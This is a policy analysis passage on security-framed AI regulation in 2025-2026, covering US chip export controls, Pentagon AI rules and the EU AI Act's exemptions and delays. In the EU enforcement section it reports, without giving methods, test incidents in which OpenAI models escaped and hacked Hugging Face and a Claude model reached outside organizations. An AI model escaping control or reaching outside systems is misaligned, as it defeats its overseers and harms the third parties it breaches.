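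The White House had not taken a public position on the three bills by mid-July. In September Nvidia and AMD asked the White House to persuade legislators to remove or soften them. Warren wanted Trump to confirm that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would not take part in negotiations during President Xi Jinping's visit. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, publicly made the industry's case for a defense bill without riders in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Beijing also opposed the three bills, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

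Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. Faisal describes him as the final lawmaker whose approval the package needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays Politico's report that Scott first supported the measures on December 3. The security argument therefore mainly had to persuade a handful of negotiators and committee chairs.

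At a Senate hearing that day, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's earlier bill, and accused Huang of now claiming to support it. By then Nvidia had less to lose, because it had told investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped selling licensed H200 chips, although it had still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the previous quarter.

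Negotiators had not published the final text by December 5. Both chambers still had to pass it, and Trump had to sign it. The Washington Sun's headline that week was *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

Sponsors made much the same argument about China in 2025 and 2026, but GAIN AI failed and its successors advanced. The White House's support for Nvidia best explains the 2025 failure. In 2026 the sponsors had a bill they could describe as Trump's own policy, and they agreed to a time limit and a weaker rule on servicing machines. These concessions probably made the package easier to accept.

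### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in a data center abroad, such as in Malaysia, and sending its work over the internet. Controls on sales to China do not stop this, because the chip never enters China.

On November 16 the Commerce Department released a rule to close this loophole (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*), and it took effect on November 19. Companies now need a license for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act also addresses remote access. Like the proposed ban on Chinese cars, its provisions would be harder for a later administration to undo than a department's rule.

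Dille describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang. According to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), Huang had resigned earlier in November after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23 after saying that his return posed no national security risk. The scandal may have helped persuade Scott in December, but it cannot explain why Senate leaders adopted the chip bills in July.

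### Smuggling and Chinese laboratories

Huang acknowledged at the December hearing that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The admission is useful evidence because it hurt his own case. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips that defendants had exported or tried to export.

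Smuggling shows that people can evade the controls, but also that Chinese buyers want the chips enough to break the law. Better tracking would raise smugglers' costs. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for US government audits. Congress was preparing to make tracking compulsory at the time, so the bill may have influenced the announcement.

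There is less evidence about the effect on Chinese AI developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In November 2026 The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign data centers. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and a forecast is weaker evidence than an actual delay, but the report suggests that closing the rental loophole could matter more than another limit on sales.

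The controls have not produced a large gap in abilities so far, judging by the four-to-seven-month lag in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute found. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

### What American developers would have to do

None of these measures requires an American company to test an AI model, report an accident or delay a dangerous release.

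| Measure | Duties it creates | Duty to test AI models | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Chipmakers offer chips to American buyers first | None | Left out of the fiscal 2026 law |
| January 2026 rule | Exporters meet volume limits, check customers and have chips tested | None | In force |
| Chip Security Act | Exported chips have location checks or similar controls | None | Expected in the fiscal 2027 bill |
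| AI OVERWATCH Act | Exporters obtain licenses, and officials justify them to Congress | None | Expected in the fiscal 2027 bill |
| November 2026 rule | Some overseas data centers need licensed chips | None | In force |

The closest thing to a duty on AI companies was an optional exemption in the AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced. It would have let an American company send chips to its own data centers in many other countries without the usual licenses. To qualify, the company would have had to protect the chips from theft and unauthorized remote use, check its customers, pass or attest to a yearly audit, and keep most of its computing power in the United States. Those conditions protect chips, so a company could have met all of them while training a model that helps people make weapons.

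The controls are safety provisions in a narrow sense, because they require exporters to prevent a foreign military from using American chips to cause harm. Like the ban on Chinese cars, they address who controls the technology and leave its behavior to other laws.

Safety advocates can reasonably answer that a longer American lead makes domestic rules easier to pass, because fear of China is the usual argument against such rules. But a lead does not produce rules by itself. The existing lead leaves room for the 30 days of government access in Trump's voluntary testing program. Congress could have put a testing requirement in the same package as the chip controls, but as far as the published texts show, it did not. The alliance's safety advocates would therefore get extra time with no guarantee that anyone uses it for safety.

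### Rules for the Pentagon's own AI

The same defense bill is much stricter about AI that the military uses. The fiscal 2026 law had already set up a committee of senior defense officials to plan for very advanced AI and its risks, according to Lawfare. It also included a framework for assessing AI models and security requirements for the AI systems the Pentagon buys, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

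The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its fiscal 2027 text, which draws on a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island. The bill's official title combines "maximizing autonomy" with review and verification of AI weapons (U.S. Senate, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*). *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the two chambers' bills in detail.

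| Subject | House bill | Senate committee bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI failures | A program to report, analyze and fix incidents | A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses |
| Weapons and targeting | A review of existing policy | Testing criteria and a review process written into law |
| Banned uses | None listed | Nuclear launch decisions, lethal force without appropriate human judgment, and tracking people in the United States |
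| Biological risks from AI models | None listed | Standards for evaluating them |
| Faster adoption | A framework for rapid deployment | A system for using AI agents on a large scale |

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) traces the Senate's limits to concerns raised by Anthropic. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the limits, as Rocco writes in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. The Senate bill would also require contractors that use AI to give the Pentagon a machine-readable list of their systems' components and update it within 48 hours of a change, according to PRIA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. This requirement would bind only companies that want defense contracts.

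The limits are looser than they appear. The ban on lethal force applies only without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a commander could argue that choosing when and where to deploy an autonomous weapon is enough judgment. The testing rules also depend on staff at the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed cutting by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress accepts that cut, the office will have far fewer people to check a larger number of systems.

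The Senate Armed Services Committee treated testing and incident reports as useful to national security, while opponents of civilian AI rules often describe similar requirements as a handicap in the race with China. The difference is partly procedural, because the armed services committees oversee the Pentagon and have little authority over commercial AI. The military also has a direct interest in weapons that work, since its soldiers may die when they fail.

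China hawks in both parties, some AI safety groups and Anthropic supported tighter chip controls, and Microsoft backed GAIN AI. Nvidia, AMD and much of the technology industry opposed them. Supporters argued that American chips would strengthen China's military and AI developers, while chipmakers argued that a ban would strengthen China's chip industry. The controls added duties to prevent foreign misuse but no safety duty for American AI developers, and the proposed testing rules cover only the Pentagon's own AI. Congress wanted to limit China's access to chips for security reasons, but the White House's position and the sponsors' concessions had more to do with why GAIN AI failed in 2025 and the later bills advanced.

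## The European Union's military exemption and delayed AI rules

The US Senate's draft defense bill would write testing rules for military AI into law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, covers civilian AI but not military AI. The EU has since postponed many of the civilian rules to make European companies more competitive.

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. It sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission proposes EU laws, and both the elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national governments, have to agree on them.

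### How the exclusion grew

The Commission's April 2021 proposal excluded only AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Interior ministries objected early to the proposal's limits on police surveillance, according to Statewatch's *Council sets the scene to weaken proposed safeguards*. In December 2022 the Council added defense and national security to the exclusion. Parliament's June 2023 version did not add them. That September, EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) warned of a "huge regulatory gap".

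The governments won, and Article 2(3) now excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of who does the work (the text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). A private contractor analyzing data for an intelligence service is therefore exempt from the Act, as is the service itself.

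France led the campaign to loosen the rules for security agencies. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of national ambassadors, which are much better evidence than public speeches. France also had programs to protect. A 2015 law gave it broad powers to run algorithms over large sets of communications metadata, according to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*.

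The governments also had a legal argument, because the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state. The Act's explanatory notes, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, add that international law is a better framework for military AI. But the treaty did not clearly require such a broad exclusion. Vogiatzoglou explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that EU courts can review national security measures that impose obligations on private companies in areas EU law covers.

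### One surveillance tool, several users

Suppose a company sells a system that compares faces on camera with a watch list. An army buys it first, and a police force buys it a year later.

| User and purpose | Does the Act cover this use? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Army, guarding a base | No | Neither the army nor the seller has duties under the Act |
| Police, scanning a public square live | Yes | Banned, with exceptions such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack |
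| Police, searching recorded footage | Yes | High-risk duties, which now start in December 2027 |
| Intelligence service, borrowing the police system | No | The seller still has duties because it also sells to the police |

Once someone uses a military system for policing, the Act covers that use, even if the system was exempt when it was first sold. A seller who markets one product for both purposes has to meet the civilian rules from the start.

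The hardest cases arise when police say they are protecting national security. The Act counts preventing threats to "public security" as law enforcement, which it covers. But as Verfassungsblog points out, EU law defines public security partly by threats to the survival of the population and to military interests. Those sound like threats to national security too. A court could reject a police claim of national security, so Investigate Europe goes too far in warning that police with such concerns could freely use AI surveillance on climate protesters. But the ruling might come years after the protest.

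The later delay widens this gap. If the police buy the system before December 2, 2027, and nobody significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties do not apply to it until August 2030. The delay does not affect the ban on live scanning, which has applied since February 2025.

### Draghi and the call for a pause

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, published *The Future of European Competitiveness* in September 2024 at the Commission's request. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States mainly in technology. Of the startups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, about 30% had moved their headquarters abroad. The report also counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology, though that count does not measure what the laws cost.

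Draghi called slow growth an "existential challenge" and made security one of his report's three main themes, alongside innovation and decarbonization. This resembles securitization, but he argued against technology rules mostly on the grounds of growth. His argument also differed from the American one about China, because he wanted Europe to catch up with the United States as well as China.

In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause. That September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules, and in November the Commission proposed one as part of its Digital Omnibus package. More than 120 civil society groups and unions opposed the wider package, saying it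 would weaken people's rights. The Trump administration was also pressing the EU to loosen its technology rules, so European companies may not have been the only influence on the Commission.

### What compliance would cost

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, for a total of about 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The researchers who produced the Commission's figures disputed that calculation.

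The per-product figures leave out the quality management system that suppliers also need. The study for the Commission estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A company that sells 100 systems would pay about €1,900 to €3,300 for each, whereas a startup that sells one would pay more than the product is worth. This is a good argument for helping small companies but a weaker one for giving large companies such as Airbus more time. The omnibus does let all small and medium-sized firms use a simpler version of the quality management system.

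The missing technical standards gave supporters of a delay a better argument. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight means. The standards bodies were late, and many countries had not set up authorities to check compliance. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the AI omnibus, cite both problems as the reason for the delay but do not estimate the cost. This argument would justify a delay even if Europe had no foreign competitors.

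### What the omnibus changed

| Duty | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Final law | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2, 2026 | When standards are ready, or December 2, 2027, at the latest | December 2, 2027 | Delayed |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | When standards are ready, or August 2, 2028, at the latest | August 2, 2028 | Delayed |
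| Staff training | Ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy | No general duty on companies | Take measures to support AI literacy | Weakened |
| Public registration of systems in high-risk fields that the company considers low-risk | Required | Removed | Required, with less information | Weakened |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | February 2, 2027 | December 2, 2026 | Delayed |
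| Ban on AI tools for sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | None | None | December 2, 2026 | Newly added |

The change to registration removes useful public information. A company that offers AI for hiring can decide that its product is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow task. Under the 2024 text, it had to publish a short summary of its reasons. The company must still write an assessment and show it to regulators on request, but job applicants and journalists will no longer see the summary.

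The AI Act will also no longer apply directly to AI in industrial machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. If it meets that deadline, workers will lose little protection except during the delay. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that talks stalled in April 2026 over how to treat products that already have their own safety laws. The deal reached on May 7 included the machinery exemption, which AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes to lobbying by German Chancellor Friedrich Merz. Germany has a large machinery industry, so the exemption is a fairly clear case of industrial policy.

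National governments also disagreed with the Commission. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reports that they produced 226 pages of comments and amendments in February 2026. In April the Council of the EU (2026) listed five topics on which it wanted governments to be flexible, including the new bans and the division of powers between national regulators and the Commission's AI Office. The new dates for high-risk systems were not on the list, which suggests that the delay was no longer in dispute.

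Parliament approved the omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). It took effect on July 27, six days before the original high-risk rules would have started. The approaching start date made the omnibus the European equivalent of a must-pass bill, because rejecting it would have left companies facing rules without standards. Its ban on sexual deepfakes, which followed a scandal over Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, may also have made it easier for doubtful members to support.

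The Council of the EU's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the law to Draghi's report and describes it as a step toward a "more competitive European Union". It does not give national security as a reason.

### Rules for general-purpose models

The omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, although the chief executives had also asked for that delay. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, are presumed to pose "systemic risk". Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks such as loss of control, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

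Most companies with such models are American, while many that benefit from the high-risk delay are European. This pattern fits industrial policy, but a simpler explanation is that the argument about missing standards did not apply to the duties on models. Those duties were already in force, and developers had a code of practice for meeting them.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, restrict or recall the model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain's AI Security Institute has none of these powers. But the Commission unit that evaluates models has to oversee some of the richest companies in the world, and it had only 36 staff according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

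### Does the Act cover laboratory tests?

The first major enforcement dispute arose almost immediately. The OpenAI models whose escape became public in July had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organizations during testing. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office sent formal requests for information because the documents that both companies had volunteered were insufficient.

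The Act has two research exemptions. One covers AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so it does not cover a company preparing a commercial product. The other covers "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The companies' defense would depend on the second.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could act if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces both statements and adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

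The Act's definitions support Scannell's view. They define placing a model on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and a company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. The exception for real-world testing does not fit an escape well either. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that it was written for planned trials that authorities approve in advance.

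The Act also gives the Commission some support. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen long before release. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says that the duty to reduce systemic risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". That position is hard to reconcile with the official's promise not to enforce the Act in the testing phase.

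The Commission may be able to avoid the question. The exemption ends when a model goes on sale, so it would not protect a company that was testing a model it already sold. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the code of practice. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies kept the code's commitments to report cyber incidents and reassess risks afterward. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on another escape, in May.

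Under Scannell's reading, the Act barely regulates a dangerous model until its developer decides to sell it, even though the model can cause harm outside the laboratory before then. Under the Commission's reading, the EU could fine a company over an experiment in California for a product it never offered in Europe. Legislators could resolve the dispute by applying a few duties, such as secure testing and incident reporting, before release.

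By December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission had not found that either company broke the law in the summer's incidents.

Two coalitions changed the AI Act. France and other governments argued that national security was their own responsibility, and they widened the exclusion for military AI to cover defense and national security. European manufacturers, some AI developers, Draghi and the German government argued that the rules were too costly or came too soon. Despite opposition from civil society groups and unions, they won a delay of 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems and weaker duties on training and registration. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force. The wider exclusion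 was largely due to the security argument, with some help from the EU treaty. Competitiveness and missing standards were the main reasons for the delay, and security contributed very little.

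## What the cases share and where they differ

Security arguments appeared in the nine cases, but the results varied widely, from a ban on Chinese car software to a European delay that had little to do with security.

| Case | Argument | Main allies | Main opponents | Safety provisions and their fate | Legal status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car bills, 2017–18 | Less dependence on oil | SAFE, retired officers, carmakers, disability groups | Safety groups, trial lawyers, some Senate Democrats | State rules kept. Proposed safety reports never took effect | Expired in January 2019 |
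| Self-driving vehicle bills, 2026 | Competition with China | Carmakers, robotaxi companies, House Republicans | Unions, safety groups, governors, Democrats (mainly against the car bill) | Crash reporting weakened in the car bill. Stricter duties newly added in the truck bill | Pending |
| Chinese connected vehicles | Spying, sabotage and lost jobs | Carmakers, suppliers, unions, China hawks | Senator Rand Paul, and Ted Cruz on some clauses | Bans on Chinese software and parts newly added. Crash rules kept | Rule in force, bill awaiting votes |
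| White House AI policy | Leading China, later AI hacking | AI developers, power companies | Civil society groups | Developers' safety reports dropped. Government testing kept | Executive orders in force |
| AI safety institutes | Threats to national security | Security agencies, commerce and technology officials, AI developers | Critics of the move away from bias | Weapons and cyber tests kept. Work on bias dropped in Britain | Voluntary agreements with developers |
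| State AI laws | State rules would lose the AI race | AI developers, investors, White House | Governors, attorneys general, unions, child safety groups | Most state duties kept. Colorado's weakened | Congress refused twice, order in force |
| Frontier AI laws | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Safety groups, consumer advocates, sometimes Anthropic | Google, Meta, OpenAI and investors (on the state bills) | Bans on dangerous releases dropped. Safety plans and incident reports kept | California's law in force, New York's starts in January, federal bills pending |
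| AI chip exports | Keeping computing power from China | China hawks, some safety groups, Anthropic | Nvidia, AMD | Checks on exports newly added. No duty to test models | Commerce Department rules in force, bills expected in the NDAA |
| EU AI Act | National control of security, and competitiveness | France, Germany, manufacturers | Civil society groups, unions | High-risk duties delayed. Duties on general-purpose models kept | In force |

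Nine cases can suggest patterns but not prove them. The cases also overlap, since many of the events took place under one president and the same legislators appear in several of them. Dingell, for example, worked on the self-driving car bills in both periods and on the ban on Chinese vehicles. Because all nine cases involve an argument about security or competitiveness, they cannot show how often safety provisions fail without such an argument.

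### Foreign products and domestic duties

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, on an "open secret" in Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The cases suggest that invoking China works better for keeping Chinese products out than for freeing American companies from obligations. In 2026, a House subcommittee split along party lines over Latta's self-driving car bill, while its parent committee almost unanimously approved a vehicle bill that included a ban on imports from manufacturers controlled by a foreign adversary.

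By December 5, Congress had enacted neither the ban on Chinese cars nor the package of chip controls. The restrictions in force on vehicle software, chip sales and rented computing all came from the Commerce Department, which did not need a vote in Congress. Restrictions aimed at foreign countries have moved through committees more easily than domestic obligations, but they have taken effect mainly through executive action.

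In the exceptions, a measure aimed at China would have hurt a company with influence in Washington. GAIN AI failed in 2025 when Nvidia opposed it, and the January 2026 rule made it easier to sell a powerful chip to China. Rand Paul held up the car ban because of Mercedes-Benz, which has plants in two American states. BYD has no comparable influence in Washington, and nobody in Congress represents its workers.

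Some domestic duties have also advanced. California and New York imposed them on AI developers, the EU enforces them for general-purpose models, and the truck bill's safety rules passed committee as part of a popular highway bill. So a measure's chances seem to depend more on whether the companies it would burden have political allies than on whether it targets foreign products.

### Weapons tests and consumer protection

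Officials in Washington and London kept testing AI models for weapons and cyberattack risks but dropped work on bias. Colorado weakened its law on algorithmic discrimination, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves discrimination out. The EU postponed its rules for hiring and lending systems but not its requirements for the most powerful models.

But a security justification did not always save a provision. President Trump revoked the duty to report safety tests even though President Biden had presented it as defense planning. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which dealt largely with weapons and cyberattacks. Much of the American and British testing that survived is voluntary. Developers had little reason to fight it because they could decline a test that might delay a product.

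Some consumer rules have also fared better than the pattern predicts. The same EU law that delayed the high-risk rules added a ban on AI tools for sexual deepfakes. Minnesota's ban on tools that create fake nude images remains in effect while xAI appeals. Trump's order against state AI laws proposes to exempt child safety rules from federal preemption. The pattern holds for rules on bias but not for consumer protection rules in general, probably because the parties disagree about bias, while few politicians want to defend sexual deepfakes.

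### Broad alliances

House committees approved the self-driving car bill of 2017 unanimously and the highway bill of 2026 almost unanimously. Neither has become law, and the first expired years ago. This is not unusual, because Congress enacts only a small percentage of the bills its members introduce. A committee vote also commits members to little, since they can support a bill they expect the other chamber to change or stop.

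Broad alliances have been better at blocking bills, because their members can oppose a bill without agreeing on what should replace it. The governors, unions, child safety groups and populist Republicans who opposed the ten-year moratorium wanted different things from AI policy, but together they helped persuade the Senate to drop the moratorium.

The EU's omnibus is an exception because its broad alliance of governments and manufacturers produced a law, helped by an approaching deadline. Trump, by contrast, needed no legislative alliance to revoke Biden's order, and any president can revoke a predecessor's order just as easily.

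### Preemption with and without a replacement

Congress has so far rejected attempts to displace state AI laws without a federal standard to replace them. The House passed the moratorium once, but as part of a much larger budget bill. When Republican leaders considered using the defense bill instead, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, promised that his party would block the whole bill if it included preemption, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*.

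Voters also seem to dislike preemption. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, only 16% wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Half would accept state rules until a federal law exists, and 20% would accept them indefinitely. The group favors regulation and chose the questions, but different wording would probably not reverse so wide a gap.

Offering federal safety measures in place of state rules has not been enough to win preemption either. The 2017 car bill included safety reports, Latta's 2026 bill included a safety case, and the June 2026 draft on frontier AI included licensed auditors. None has passed, and Trahan has since proposed letting states exceed the FRONTIER Act's requirements. The truck bill is a partial exception, because its preemption clause would take little new power from states and caused little trouble in committee.

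### Studies of policy texts, hearings and comments

Researchers have begun to study larger collections of AI policies. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scores how much a policy concerns each of five subjects: safety, national security, industrial policy, civil rights and antitrust. They calibrated it on 91 policies, interviewed 24 experts, and checked it against another 883 documents. The tool splits each policy into 200-word passages and measures how close each passage is in meaning to 31 descriptions, such as "Cyber Defense & Resilience". It keeps the best match for each description and weights the descriptions within each subject.

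The 20 policies that the researchers had classified as safety policies averaged 53.3 out of 100 on safety and 54.7 on national security. This supports the impression from the cases that the two subjects are hard to separate. But some of the overlap comes from the scoring method. Critical infrastructure and cyber defense make up 35% of the national security score, and cybersecurity 15% of the safety score, so a bill about hacking will score well on both.

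The tool also measures only whether a law covers a topic, not what the law does about it. The EU AI Act scores 52.89 on national security, although it excludes AI used solely for that purpose. The study is good evidence that safety laws and security laws cover similar subjects, but it cannot show whether a security argument strengthened or weakened a duty.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) coded about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Three ideas recurred: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies advance American values, an idea Leach calls "AI nationalism". One chief executive warned senators against adopting Chinese-style regulation, and an Nvidia executive asked them to balance security concerns against preserving the American lead. Ten witnesses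 came from the technology industry, but their exact share is uncertain because the paper gives the total as 21 in one place and 16 in another.

Leach argues that these ideas discourage serious regulation. However, senators can repeat an industry's language without adopting its position on a bill, as the later records of two senators in the study show. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said that a pause in AI development was not going to happen, but he later sponsored a bill to require federal testing of advanced models. Chris Coons worried about China spreading its values through AI and later sponsored testing rules for military AI.

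Written comments to federal agencies leave a clearer record. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared comments of equal length. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society organizations cited 2.3 times as many. Universities also cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

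One theory of regulatory capture holds that companies overwhelm agencies with technical information. Tran and her colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone have this effect. But a citation count does not measure influence, and a company that can meet officials privately may not need a well-documented comment. Companies may also leave that work to trade associations, which often represent the same businesses and cited more than three times as many legal sources.

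Wei, Ezell and colleagues study industry influence on AI policy in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They define regulatory capture as a policy against the public interest that results from industry influence. In early 2024 they held 17 interview sessions with experts from government, universities and civil society, excluding anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 sessions and direct advocacy in 13. One example of agenda-setting was companies telling policymakers that the United States must avoid regulation to win an "AI arms race" with China.

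Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and most worried about rules that were too weak. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors. That is some evidence against David Sacks's charge that Anthropic wanted regulation for this purpose, but the interviews took place well before he made it. They show what informed people believed at the time, and the sample is too small to measure how often lobbying succeeds.

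*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic and describes the industry's control over regulation as a threat to the rule of law. The cases partly support both views. Companies got a shorter review period in Trump's 2026 testing order, but they failed twice to get preemption through Congress.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety evaluations can steer governments toward voluntary standards, because the companies that design the tests become the authorities on safety. It cites Anthropic's argument, in response to SB 1047, that the science of evaluation was too new for prescriptive laws. The paper is conceptual and has no sample, and it does not claim that the tests are useless. Trump's voluntary testing program fits this account, but the FRONTIER Act does not, because it would make outside checks mandatory and let officials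 suspend a model. The same kinds of tests can therefore replace regulation or help enforce it, depending on who can require them.

### Public opinion on regulation and China

Surveys offer little evidence that voters want to give up AI safety rules to beat China. In a Gallup survey, 80% of American adults, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Only 9% of adults preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

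That question did not mention China, but *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a poll that did. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the American lead, and a majority chose stricter rules. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar result from a poll that a coalition of creative organizations commissioned. The coalition had an interest in that result because it campaigns for limits on how AI companies use its members' work.

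Voters do care about the AI race with China. A year earlier, Change Research had found majorities for keeping the American lead and for slowing China's AI development. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly agrees with the White House that the country is in a competition. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults in June, found somewhat less enthusiasm. In that survey, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. It also found that 36% thought China was ahead, while 12% thought the United States was. The other polls suggest that believing China is ahead is not enough to turn people against regulation.

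Asking respondents to choose between rules and leadership also implies that having one requires giving up some of the other. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) disputes this, pointing out that China vets models before release and still competes. Respondents who agree with Carnegie may choose rules because they don't believe the warning about losing the lead.

GovAI's 2019 paper *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* randomly assigned Americans to read different arguments about an AI arms race to test whether the arguments changed their opinions. An article urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China changed little. A warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war reduced agreement with more military AI investment by 27%. But a similar warning from Stephen Hawking had no clear effect, so Musk's effect may depend on the messenger or be partly due to chance.

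Polling by the conservative America's New Majority Project found that, before respondents heard an argument about China, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. The prospect of China leading in AI could soften support for limits, but fast development remained a minority position.

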